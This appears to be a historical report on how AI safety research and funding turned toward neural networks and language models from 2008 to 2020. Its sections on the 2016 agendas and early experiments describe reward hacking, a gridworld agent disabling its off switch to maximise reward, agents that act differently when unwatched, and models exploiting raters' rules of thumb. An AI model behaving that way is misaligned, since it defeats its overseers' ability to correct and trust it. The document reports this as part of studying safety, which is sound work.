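### Did Yudkowsky think neural networks would fail?

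After large language models succeeded, LessWrong members reread Yudkowsky's posts and disagreed about what he had predicted. His critics saw a failed forecast, because he had mocked people for expecting much from neural networks, which then did extremely well. One critic proposed comparing how likely Yudkowsky would have been to write each passage if he had expected neural networks to work with how likely if he had not. Jokes about thirty years of failure seem much more natural from someone who did not expect success. The critics also pointed to his preference for designs that their builders understand in detail. He admired a walking robot controlled by about twenty artificial neurons, but each neuron had its own equation, and the builders knew what the network did.

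Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was attacking the bad argument that resembling the brain makes a program intelligent. He could reject that argument without denying that such a program could become intelligent. They add that the neural networks of 2008 were small and unimpressive, with recognizing handwritten digits among their best results, and that almost everyone misjudged how soon they would improve. In their view, his main objection was always that people could not understand neural networks well enough to trust them, and he has repeated it since.

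One defender suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of neural networks, he would probably have kept quiet to avoid encouraging a dangerous technology. The critic answered that it would then have been natural to stay silent rather than mock them, and that a prediction nobody can check deserves no credit. The critic seems right. The two did agree that the posts count against Yudkowsky's judgement of which research would succeed, but not necessarily against his judgement of which systems people could make safe.

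The claim that Yudkowsky thought neural networks would never work has the weakest support in his writing. He made a claim that strong about logic-based AI, but not about neural networks, and in 2013 he took seriously the possibility that a brain-like vision system would generalise widely. Better evidence suggests that he did not expect neural networks to work soon, but it comes mostly from his tone, since he gave no date. A forum member also recalls him writing on Facebook, between 2014 and 2017, that deep learning was not the "royal road" to general AI, but the member could not find the post, so this is weak evidence.

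Yudkowsky conceded a related error in a 2023 interview. He had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to general AI, and GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the approach could. This is good evidence that he underestimated transformers, but they did not exist in 2008, so we can't infer from it what he thought then about neural networks in general.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's plainest claim about neural networks was about safety. In his 2008 chapter, he called them a bad basis for Friendly AI and expected that to be hard to fix. This is slightly weaker than the claim people sometimes attribute to him, and in 2013 he was still willing to use neural networks for limited parts of a system.

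Which of these he believed may matter less to explaining the lag than the critics suppose. MIRI's leaders could have been quite confident that machine learning would succeed and still have spent 2014 on logic and decision theory, because they saw no way to make the resulting systems safe. Muehlhauser expected machine learning to provide the fastest route, but this did not change MIRI's research. People who proposed working on machine learning, such as Steinhardt, also had to believe that the work could help.

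### The texts and the first-mention lag

| Text | Date | On neural networks | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter | 2006 (draft); 2008 (book) | Opaque and a poor basis for Friendly AI | Warns |
| Yudkowsky's blog posts | November 2008 | Useful, but oversold by comparison with the brain | Sceptical; none of the four codes |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | March 2012 | One example of how neuroscience had helped AI | Passing mention |
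| Muehlhauser's transparency post | 25 August 2013 | Neural networks and deep learning are hard to inspect; methods for reading them need work | Warns; proposes research |
| MIRI strategy conversation | October 2013 | Machine learning is probably the fastest route, but hard to make safe afterwards | Likely route; warns |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | Part of AI's history; related methods may be unsafe | Passing mention; warns about related methods |
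| MIRI's technical agenda | December 2014 | No topic devoted to them | Ignores |
| Russell and colleagues | January 2015 (first version) | Verification, and how learned concepts generalise | Proposes research |
| Steinhardt's essay | June 2015 | Machine learning systems already have some of the problems of advanced AI | Proposes research |

The first mention of deep learning in AI risk writing was in Muehlhauser's MIRI post of 25 August 2013, a little over ten months after the full ImageNet results of 13 October 2012. Yudkowsky's warning about neural networks had appeared in 2008, about four years before those results. Engineers had raised the problem even earlier, and Muehlhauser's post quotes a 1996 passage in which Whitby calls software based on neural networks "inscrutable". Muehlhauser did not mention AlexNet and relied largely on sources older than the 2012 ImageNet contest, so he might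 well have written the same post if AlexNet had lost.

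## When research agendas took up neural networks and language models

In May 2016, MIRI announced that half of its team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time on machine learning for at least a year. The others would continue with the December 2014 agenda.

MIRI's stated reason was deep learning's recent progress, which suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be very powerful and general. The three researchers therefore wanted to know what would happen if similar methods produced general AI, meaning AI that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as a human. MIRI did not claim that these methods would produce it.

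### The agendas of 2016

In June, a larger group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published an agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It described five problems that could lead to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a side effect). If its reward depends on how little mess it sees, it might switch off its own camera (reward hacking). Its owners can't inspect every job closely, so it has to learn from signs of success that are easy to check but imperfect (the problem of scalable oversight). The robot also has to try new things in order to learn, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Cleaning methods that worked in an office might also be dangerous in a factory.

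Amodei and colleagues wrote about systems trained by supervised learning or reinforcement learning. They expected accidents to matter more as reinforcement learning improved, as agents and their surroundings became more complex, and as systems acted with less human control. They did not assume that anyone would build a superintelligence, and thought that arguments about such extreme cases could become needlessly speculative. They also said that MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning.

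*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested experiments for all five of its problems. To study side effects, researchers could have an agent move a block through a room full of vases, changing the layout each time, and see whether it learned to avoid the vases without being told to. To study oversight, they could let an agent see its reward in only 10% of its attempts at a simple task, then move on to Atari games. They could also train a speech recogniser on clear recordings and test whether it can detect when background noise or an unfamiliar accent has made it unreliable. Olah (2016) announced the agenda on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and called for grounding safety concerns in real machine learning research.

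MIRI's full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, followed in July. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed eight topics. Three were about building systems that detect when their training examples leave a new case ambiguous, imitate people reliably, and act in ways an overseer can judge. Two were about giving systems goals that refer to the world rather than to sensor readings, and learned concepts that exclude strange borderline cases. The last three were limiting side effects, getting a system to stop once it has done a task well enough, and removing its incentives to deceive people or compete with them for resources.

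Much of this overlaps with the June agenda. A chart in MIRI's *New paper*, the post that introduced the eight topics, matches all of the five concrete problems but safe exploration with at least one of the topics. According to the post, Amodei and colleagues started with the long-term problems that were easiest to study in existing systems, MIRI's 2014 agenda started with the problems that people understood least, and the new agenda was somewhere in between.

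Taylor explained its assumptions in a talk that summer, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She assumed that future AI would probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning, that general AI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that building AI for limited tasks such as curing cancer was a good idea. She wasn't confident in all three, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

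Taylor and colleagues set a much higher standard than machine learning researchers usually did. They had in mind guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they wanted solutions that would still work for far more capable systems. One of their starting points was an existing method called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples so far. If the rules agree about a new case, it answers. If they disagree, it asks a person. In the simplest version, one of *N* candidate rules is exactly right and the person never errs, so each question eliminates at least one wrong rule:

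number of questions ≤ *N* − 1

The learner never gives a wrong answer, and with 100 candidate rules it asks at most 99 questions. But a network the size of AlexNet has so many possible weight settings that this limit is useless. Taylor and colleagues knew that efficient versions existed only for simple sets of rules, and listed extending them to neural networks as a research topic.

This kind of work requires mathematics but no trained network. In August, MIRI described the aim as developing formal models and theoretical tools for systems similar in character to current machine learning. The July agenda was therefore about machine learning, but it proposed mostly theoretical research.

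Paul Christiano, who had worked on the June agenda, made a broader argument in an essay dated 19 November 2016. He called general AI "prosaic" if people could build it without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10% and thought prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of safety research.

He expected some people to reply that it was better to wait until the details were known. He answered that existing safety proposals hardly depended on those details, and that the benefit of waiting was limited even in the worst case. If each possible design needed completely different safety research, and the most likely design had probability *p*, researchers could bet on that design now. Knowing the right design in advance would then speed up their work by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If *p* were one quarter, the limit would be four.

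MIRI researchers made the stronger objection that nobody could make prosaic AI safe without understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that the arguments so far were nowhere near rigorous enough. If the problem was insoluble, he wanted to find out early, because AI developers would then need to agree on a different approach. This seems a good reason to study the problem even for someone who shares MIRI's pessimism, though it doesn't settle how many people should.

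Christiano did not propose particular experiments. He thought the available ideas were still too vague to turn into code, and that researchers would need better ones before they knew which experiments to run.

### The first experiments

Seven months later, in June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which they trained agents without giving them a score to maximise. The authors came mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind, and their paper appeared in the same month as the transformer.

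Their method used two neural networks. One chose the agent's actions. The other, the reward predictor, estimated how much a person would like them. A person watched two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the predictor assigns to the two clips, it gives the first clip this chance of winning:

*P*(first clip preferred) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

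If two clips had equal predicted reward totals, the person was predicted to prefer each with a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 raised the probability for the higher-scoring clip to 73%, and a lead of 3 raised it to 95%. Training adjusted the predictor's weights until these probabilities fitted the person's choices. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. The person then compared clips of the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeated.

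Researchers had trained agents on human ratings before, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of several simulated robotics tasks and nearly matched the results of training on the true reward. They also used 5,500 comparisons for each of the seven Atari games from the DQN preprint. The agent never got past the first level of one game, but in another it did better than an agent trained with the real score. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

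They also produced a small example of reward hacking. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely, because the predictor had captured only part of what people wanted. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

In November 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares, and together they cover eight problems, including side effects, safe exploration, and agents that behave differently when nobody is watching. The agent sees a reward, and the researchers also calculate a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what they really want.

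In the off-switch environment, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. On the direct route it has to cross a square that stops it half of the time, and it then stays there, losing points, until the 100 steps are up. It can take a longer route and press a button that disables the interruption. Suppose that the direct route takes 10 steps and the longer one 16 (the lengths are invented):

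direct route: ½ × (50 − 10) + ½ × (−100) = −30

route past the button: 50 − 16 = 34

An agent that maximises its reward will disable its own off switch. The hidden score counts only uninterrupted runs, so the direct route gets 40 and the route past the button still gets 34.

Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, one of them an extension of DQN. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this was unsurprising, because neither agent could learn about the hidden score. The main contribution was the tests, which other researchers could use to try out better agents.

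Both papers drew on the 2016 agendas. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict rewards from limited feedback, and had asked for collections of toy environments. Leike and colleagues cited that agenda and MIRI's as attempts to turn general worries into technical problems. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also presented one of its 2017 papers on reinforcement learning as a contribution to safe exploration. The June agenda had therefore influenced published research within about a year and a half.

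### MIRI looks for an alternative

In April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that its senior staff now thought general AI was likely to come sooner than they had expected. Part of their evidence was AlphaGo, which had beaten top Go players without any major conceptual breakthrough. They also gave more weight to the possibility that general AI would resemble the machine learning of the time, and began looking for software engineers to test safety ideas.

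In the same year, MIRI cut back its work on the machine learning agenda. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the staff still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than their other research. The researchers working on the agenda moved to other projects.

Nate Soares, MIRI's director, had been scoring its progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). For 2016 he gave a 5 to the work on logical uncertainty, which was part of the older agenda. He had predicted a 3 for each of the two other headings that covered most of the machine learning work, but he gave them a 1 and a 2. These scores are one person's judgements, and the machine learning agenda was only a few months old, but they fit the later explanation.

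The research that MIRI took up instead involved more programming. In MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), Soares described a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their weights. He wanted a method that could be as widely useful but would produce results people could understand from the start. He did not expect it to classify pictures of cats any time soon. He thought even great progress in making current systems more robust would not be enough, because a general AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque. MIRI (2017) had also confirmed that it would continue agent foundations, its mathematical research on idealised agents.

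MIRI's staff came to take machine learning more seriously as a route to general AI while doing less research on how to make it safe. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in October 2013, when he doubted that anyone could make a powerful AI safe after building it without regard to safety. MIRI later described 2017 to 2020 as a period of engineering-heavy research, so counting its programmers or experiments would give the misleading impression that it had turned to neural networks.

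From early 2017 MIRI also kept many of its results private, which makes its later work hard to measure. The share of its public work devoted to machine learning reached about half in 2016 and then fell. A majority lag requires a share of more than half, so MIRI never met the threshold.

### From the transformer to work on language models

The 2016 agendas already mentioned programs that write text. Amodei and colleagues warned that a language model might produce offensive text while being confident that nothing was wrong with it. Taylor and colleagues imagined an AI that writes novels and earns rewards from human readers. Copying a book is easier than detecting the copy, so the AI might plagiarise and be rewarded for it. Both agendas appeared about a year before the transformer, so the first-mention lag for language models is negative.

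Experiments took longer. In September 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues) applied the method of comparing pairs to text. People compared writing samples from a version of GPT-2 instead of video clips. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue a text in a positive tone or with vivid physical description.

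Summaries were harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the original, though they skipped irrelevant introductions. The raters liked these summaries very much, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the raters were using simple rules of thumb and that the models had learned to exploit this. The problem of scalable oversight from the 2016 agenda had now appeared in a real language model, since the researchers could afford the ratings but the ratings did not quite measure what they wanted.

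They said they had chosen language because complex information about human values often comes in words, so they thought that learning rewards for language was important for making reinforcement learning safe in real tasks. Three of them (Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown) had also worked on the 2017 experiment. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021).

Nisan Stiennon and others at OpenAI returned to summarization in September 2020, with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. People now preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for the same posts. This came four months after GPT-3, but it continued work from 2019, so GPT-3 is very unlikely to have prompted it.

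In March 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind published a paper on the alignment of "language agents", AI systems that act by producing text. They discussed how mistakes in specifying what such a system should do could lead it to deceive or manipulate people, and reviewed ways to avoid this, but reported no experiments. Their paper is probably the closest thing to a first safety agenda for language models, since it surveys a set of problems and is about language throughout.

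In December 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic set out an agenda for making language assistants helpful, honest and harmless, and compared several ways of training models towards that aim. In March 2022, OpenAI researchers described InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions using human demonstrations and comparisons. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Christiano and Jan Leike, the first two authors on the 2017 paper, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Researchers had taken the method from Atari games to a commercial language model in less than five years.

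### Was the second turn faster?

The table gives the time in months from each milestone to four responses. A negative number means that the response came first.

| Milestone | Machine learning agenda (June 2016) | Experiment with human comparisons (June 2017) | Same method on a language model (September 2019) | Language model agenda (March 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (October 2012) | 44 | 56 | 83 | 101 |
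| DQN, preprint (December 2013) | 30 | 42 | 69 | 87 |
| DQN, *Nature* (February 2015) | 16 | 28 | 55 | 73 |
| AlphaGo, paper (January 2016) | 5 | 17 | 44 | 62 |
| Transformer (June 2017) | −12 | 0 | 27 | 45 |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | −32 | −20 | 7 | 25 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | −47 | −35 | −8 | 10 |

The agenda lag for neural networks is 44 months from AlexNet, 30 from the DQN preprint and 5 from AlphaGo. Each figure would be one month shorter if we counted MIRI's May 2016 announcement instead. The June agenda covers machine learning in general, but it seems fair to count it because Amodei and colleagues gave the trend towards deep reinforcement learning as a reason for the work, and most of their proposed experiments suit neural networks well.

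The documents contain more about DQN and AlphaGo than about AlexNet. Taylor and colleagues began their case for the July agenda with recent results in image captioning, Atari games and Go. They cited the AlexNet paper only later, as an example of a program that imitates how people label pictures. Christiano and colleagues cited the DQN and AlphaGo papers as successes on tasks with a clear score, and wanted to extend such methods to tasks without one. This favours measuring the lag from AlphaGo (months) or DQN (two to three years) rather than from AlexNet (nearly four years).

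Five months from AlphaGo is probably too short an estimate of the delay, however. Amodei and colleagues wrote that earlier informal posts by two of them had inspired parts of the agenda. Christiano's dated from 2015, before the AlphaGo paper. AlphaGo may have made people keener to publish or read such an agenda, but some of the agenda's ideas already existed.

How the two turns compare depends on which milestones we match. AlexNet and the transformer were both designs that did one task well and that others then built on. The agenda on neural networks came 44 months after AlexNet, and the agenda on language models came 45 months after the transformer. The corresponding experiments came after 56 and 27 months. DQN and GPT-2 each showed a single design or model handling several tasks. Counting from the DQN preprint and GPT-2, the agendas took 30 and 25 months and the experiments took 42 and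 7. AlphaGo and GPT-3 were the last milestones before the two agendas. By this measure the second agenda was slower, taking 10 months compared with 5 for the first, but the experiment on language models had come out before GPT-3.

Experiments came sooner the second time under every pairing, but agendas did not. Part of the reason for the quick experiments, according to Ziegler and colleagues, is that they applied an existing way of learning rewards, which recent advances in training language models let them use on text. The slower agenda may not have mattered much, because the problems listed in 2016 were general enough to cover language models and researchers could start work without a new list. The agenda came a year before the experiment in the first turn and a year and a half after it in the second.

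The seven months between GPT-2's announcement and the first experiment reflect OpenAI's speed more than the field's. OpenAI had built GPT-2 and could work on it before announcing it. Researchers elsewhere did not get the full model until November 2019, two months after Ziegler and colleagues published their results.

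## What grants paid for from 2015

AI safety researchers could compete for grants in 2015, a year before the machine learning agendas of 2016. In January 2015, after the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy, a funder created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered the resulting competition the first aimed at mainstream academic work on the subject.

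### The 2015 competition

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the first round would distribute about $6 million to projects lasting up to three years. The suggested topics in computer science were verification, security, human control, and "validity", or ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted effects. The list did not mention neural networks, but any project on making AI more robust or beneficial was eligible. The institute expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on education, law, ethics and economics.

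Nearly 300 applicants responded. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts their requests at $105 million in total and the number of reviewers at 16. Applicants who passed the first round submitted full proposals by 17 May, and a review panel met in late June to choose the winners. About one in eight applicants got a grant.

The Future of Life Institute's totals for the programme differ in what they cover. The largest, in the title of *$11M AI safety research program launched*, combines Musk's $10 million with a contribution from Open Philanthropy. The figure of "about $7 million" covers only the first round. Musk's share of that round was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute kept Musk's other $4 million for later.

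The amounts recommended for the 37 projects total $6,704,830, somewhat less than the money available. One possible reason is that Musk's donation had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, which made it hard to spend in full on shorter projects. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a lower figure, $6.5 million, perhaps because some projects received less than the panel recommended.

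### What the 37 projects studied

The table sorts the projects by the research proposed in their summaries, and the percentages are based on the recommended amounts. Each project appears once, although several would fit in more than one row.

| Object of study | Lead investigators | Projects | Money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Herd, Li, Sotala | 3 | $240,042 | 3.6% |
| Machine learning in general | Dietterich, Liang, Rubinstein, Ziebart | 4 | $687,939 | 10.3% |
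| Learning what people want | Christiano, Evans, Russell | 3 | $619,939 | 9.2% |
| Formal proof, logic and guaranteed reasoning | Aiken, Ermon, Fallenstein, Kumar, Platzer | 5 | $837,563 | 12.5% |
| Ethical behaviour in AI systems | Conitzer, Rossi, Weld, Weller | 4 | $725,000 | 10.8% |
| Other technical work | Ouyang, Parkes, Steunebrink, Veloso | 4 | $696,400 | 10.4% |
| Policy, law, economics and forecasting | Asaro, Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Roff, Selman, Webb, Wellman, Wooldridge | 10 | $2,449,140 | 36.5% |
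| Education and workshops | Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach | 4 | $448,807 | 6.7% |

Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech received the largest of the three neural-network grants, $121,642. Researchers had recently found that they could make deep networks misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Li wanted to predict when deep convolutional networks, such as AlexNet, would be wrong. He proposed to find the region of possible images that a trained network handles well, then measure how far a new image lies from that region. A robot could use the resulting confidence estimate to avoid acting on a doubtful answer.

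Seth Herd at the University of Colorado got $98,400 to study a neural network model of human motivation. He planned to put it in a very simple environment and see whether its original motivations and its concepts changed as it learned. Kaj Sotala got $20,000, the smallest of the 37 grants, to study whether deep learning could acquire moral concepts, since the concepts that deep networks learn seemed to resemble human ones in some ways. Herd's model came from neuroscience, so a count of only the deep learning grants would probably include just Li's and Sotala's, which made up 2.1% of the money.

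The four projects on machine learning in general addressed problems that neural networks certainly have. Percy Liang at Stanford, for example, wanted systems to detect when their assumptions no longer hold. He pointed out that a self-driving car might do well in most conditions and still fail badly in a natural disaster. Brian Ziebart wanted to stop programs from being overconfident in unfamiliar situations by having them prepare for the worst case. If *C* is the set of all data sources that fit the observations so far, his approach amounts to choosing the prediction rule *f* that solves:

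minimise over *f* the largest value, over all *Q* in *C*, of [ expected loss of *f* on data from *Q* ]

If every wolf in a set of photographs stands in snow, an ordinary program may learn to treat snow as a sign of wolves and make very confident predictions. Ziebart's kind of program would also account for data sources in which wolves stand on grass, and would be less confident unless the observations ruled out those sources. This could be useful for neural networks, but nothing in his summary is specific to them.

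The formal projects were based on a different picture of advanced AI. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to study agents that rewrite themselves only when they can prove that the new version is safe. Such an agent has to trust its successor's proofs. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent one could "prove" that any action was safe. Kumar planned to build a toy version of some partial solutions that until then existed only on paper. Benja Fallenstein's $250,000 grant for MIRI covered related theoretical work.

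Bas Steunebrink's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA won $196,650 after arguing that this kind of proof was the wrong approach, because it depended on unrealistic assumptions and ran into logical paradoxes. The group preferred systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that work in practice. The panel evidently did not require applicants to share one view of how advanced AI would work.

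Several of the ethics projects also belonged to older traditions in AI. Francesca Rossi, who received $275,000, planned to write ethical "laws" as constraints within existing logic-based methods. Most of the policy projects did not depend on any particular AI technique. Heather Roff studied human control of weapons, Peter Asaro studied legal liability, and Michael Webb studied how to tax and redistribute income in an automated economy.

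Owen Cotton-Barratt's project was the closest to this report's question. He received $119,670 to model how safety funders should divide their money between near-term and long-term work, and between possible AI designs. In his summary, he did not expect superintelligent systems to use "the same architectures we use today". He saw this as a possible reason to build up the field's general abilities first. But he also noted the counterargument that more people will be available later to work on long-term problems, while work on near-term problems has to happen soon or not at all.

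### How much the categories matter

Of the recommended money, $3,806,883 was for technical projects, which fill the first six rows of the table. Projects on neural networks account for 6.3% of that amount. Adding every project on machine learning in general raises the share to 24%, and also adding the projects on learning what people want raises it to 41%.

The share passes half, at 51%, only if we also count the projects of Daniel Weld and David Parkes, whose abstracts mention reinforcement learning. That seems far too generous. Parkes wanted to use economic theory to design rules for large numbers of interacting AIs, and Weld wanted planning programs to respect social norms. Weld's abstract does cite AI's recent success at Atari games as one reason to worry about harmful side effects, so DQN had probably influenced at least one applicant, even though his proposal was not about neural networks.

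Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge, more than six times as much as the three neural-network projects combined. Without that award, the share of funding for neural networks would be 4.6% instead of 3.6%. Either way, in mid-2015, almost three years after AlexNet, the competition paid for very little safety research specifically on neural networks.

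Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners and suggested that the terms of the competition were partly responsible. The reviewers may therefore have had less to do with it than it seems. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it limited universities' overhead charges to 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy did not get to ask these applicants why, so its explanation is a guess. It is plausible, though, because deep learning was already attracting a lot of commercial money by 2015, and researchers in the field had less need of a small grant with a long application.

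The rejected proposals are confidential. We therefore can't tell whether few people proposed work on neural networks or whether the panel turned them down.

### What came of the grants

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* revisited the programme after a year and a half. By the institute's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy used these figures only as a rough sign of how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety.

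The count of papers is a little high. The Future of Life Institute lists 43 publications, but several are working papers or technical reports, and one dates from 2013, before the programme existed. The list includes work that safety researchers later discussed a great deal, such as *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. None of the 43 titles mentions neural networks or deep learning. Titles are only a rough guide, and multi-year projects had time to publish more, but these early publications don't suggest that the mix of projects understated the interest in deep learning.

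Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers described their proposals as safety work and then did what they would have done anyway. Such relabelling would distort any measure based on grants. If a deep learning researcher relabels an existing project, the records show a turn to neural networks that never happened. Relabelled work in formal verification or planning would make the field look slower to change. Open Philanthropy did not name the projects it had in mind, so we can't correct for either error.

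Open Philanthropy was fairly positive about the rest. Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow, and it might have funded nine others itself. About eight of the 37 had probably been funded only because of its contribution, and six of those had gone fairly well by the end of their first year. It was surprised by how cheap many projects were. A typical three-year project had about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

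Its adviser Dario Amodei sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that might otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten passed that round, and four won grants. The June 2016 agenda on machine learning, with Amodei as first author, came out less than a year after the awards.

### Open Philanthropy's own grants

Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger funder of AI safety than the 2015 competition had been. Its grants covered both technical research and governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made at least partly for governance from 2015 to 2020. Open Philanthropy estimated that 22 of them were more than 90% for that purpose. Some were large compared with technical grants. Good Ventures lists a May 2017 grant of $1,536,222 to the UCLA School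 of Law for AI governance, which was more than Percy Liang received that month for technical research.

The next table lists the main technical grants. It leaves out grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, which also worked on other catastrophic risks.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Main object of the technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | about $5.6 million | Learning what people want |
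| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Agent foundations and machine learning theory |
| 2017 (March) | OpenAI | $30 million | Neural networks, mostly not safety research |
| 2017 (May) | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | Machine learning in general |
| 2017 (July) | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million | Deep learning |
| 2017 (October) | MIRI | $3.75 million | Agent foundations and alternatives to current methods |
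| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | As in 2017 |
| 2019 | AI fellowships | $2,325,000 | Mostly machine learning |
| 2020 | MIRI | about $7.7 million | As in 2017 |
| 2020 | AI fellowships | $2.3 million | Mostly machine learning |

In 2016, most of the grant money for technical research went to Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley, which worked on how machines could learn human preferences. Neural networks were not its main subject.

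Grantmaking changed in 2017, most clearly in July, when Open Philanthropy gave the Montreal institute $2.4 million, ten times what the three neural-network projects had received in 2015. The institute's best-known member was the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Open Philanthropy (2017) called his group one of the world's leading deep learning laboratories and wanted it to take up safety research.

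Liang's grant was more than five times the size of the one he won in 2015. Open Philanthropy described it as one of several it planned to make to top AI researchers, partly to train younger people and establish safety as a field. So by mid-2017 Open Philanthropy was deliberately trying to bring machine learning researchers into the field, which the 2015 competition had done only in part.

### When neural networks overtook other technical work

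The date depends mostly on how we count the OpenAI grant. At $30 million, it was much larger than all the other technical grants of 2017 combined. OpenAI worked mainly on neural networks, so counting the whole grant as neural network funding puts neural networks ahead from March 2017.

But not all of the $30 million was for technical safety research. Open Philanthropy later estimated that between 35% and 90% of the grant had effectively supported governance, which leaves between $3 million and $19.5 million for everything else. Adding the Montreal grant would bring the 2017 total for neural networks to between $5.4 million and $21.9 million. Even the low end is slightly more than the total for MIRI and Liang, which was about $5.1 million.

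Even the lower figure may be too high. According to Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support*, most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI, not on making it safe. Open Philanthropy (2017) also said that the case for the grant depended on a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. The grant therefore paid for influence over OpenAI as much as for research.

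*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. The OpenAI grant alone paid $10 million a year, so the estimate can't have included the whole grant.

Without OpenAI, the lead disappears. The Montreal grant was smaller than MIRI's $3.75 million. Counting Liang's grant as work on neural networks brings the total to $3,737,600, which is $12,400 less than MIRI received, a negligible difference. Open Philanthropy also gave about $1.5 million that October to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, who worked on robots that learn. Counting that grant too would put the total above MIRI's.

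MIRI's large grant did not mean that Open Philanthropy had come to prefer its approach. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* (2017) explains that when the funder gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it had found the technical quality of the research hard to judge and did not want to seem to endorse it too strongly. It then increased its support for MIRI in the same year that it began funding deep learning laboratories, so money for neural networks did not replace money for the older kind of research.

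The order also reversed later, when MIRI's 2019 grant was slightly larger than that year's fellowships for doctoral students in AI. Its 2020 grant was more than three times as large as the next class of fellowships. Many, but not all, of the fellows worked on neural networks, and some did not work mainly on safety. Comparing grants by award year exaggerates these swings, because a multi-year grant counts in full in that year. In 2019 OpenAI was still receiving $10 million a year from its 2017 grant. Spread over their terms, MIRI's 2017 grant came to $1.25 million a year and Montreal's to $600,000.

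### The lag in grants

The 2015 awards came 33 months after AlexNet, 19 months after the DQN preprint and six months before the AlphaGo paper. They also came 11 months before the first full agenda for neural network safety, published in June 2016, so a few researchers had money to study the subject before that agenda existed.

The majority lag is longer and much less certain. If we count the technical part of the OpenAI grant, money for neural networks passed money for other technical work in March 2017. That is 53 months after AlexNet, 39 months after the DQN preprint, 14 months after the AlphaGo paper and three months before the transformer. Without the OpenAI grant, the main grants give no clear date before the end of 2020.

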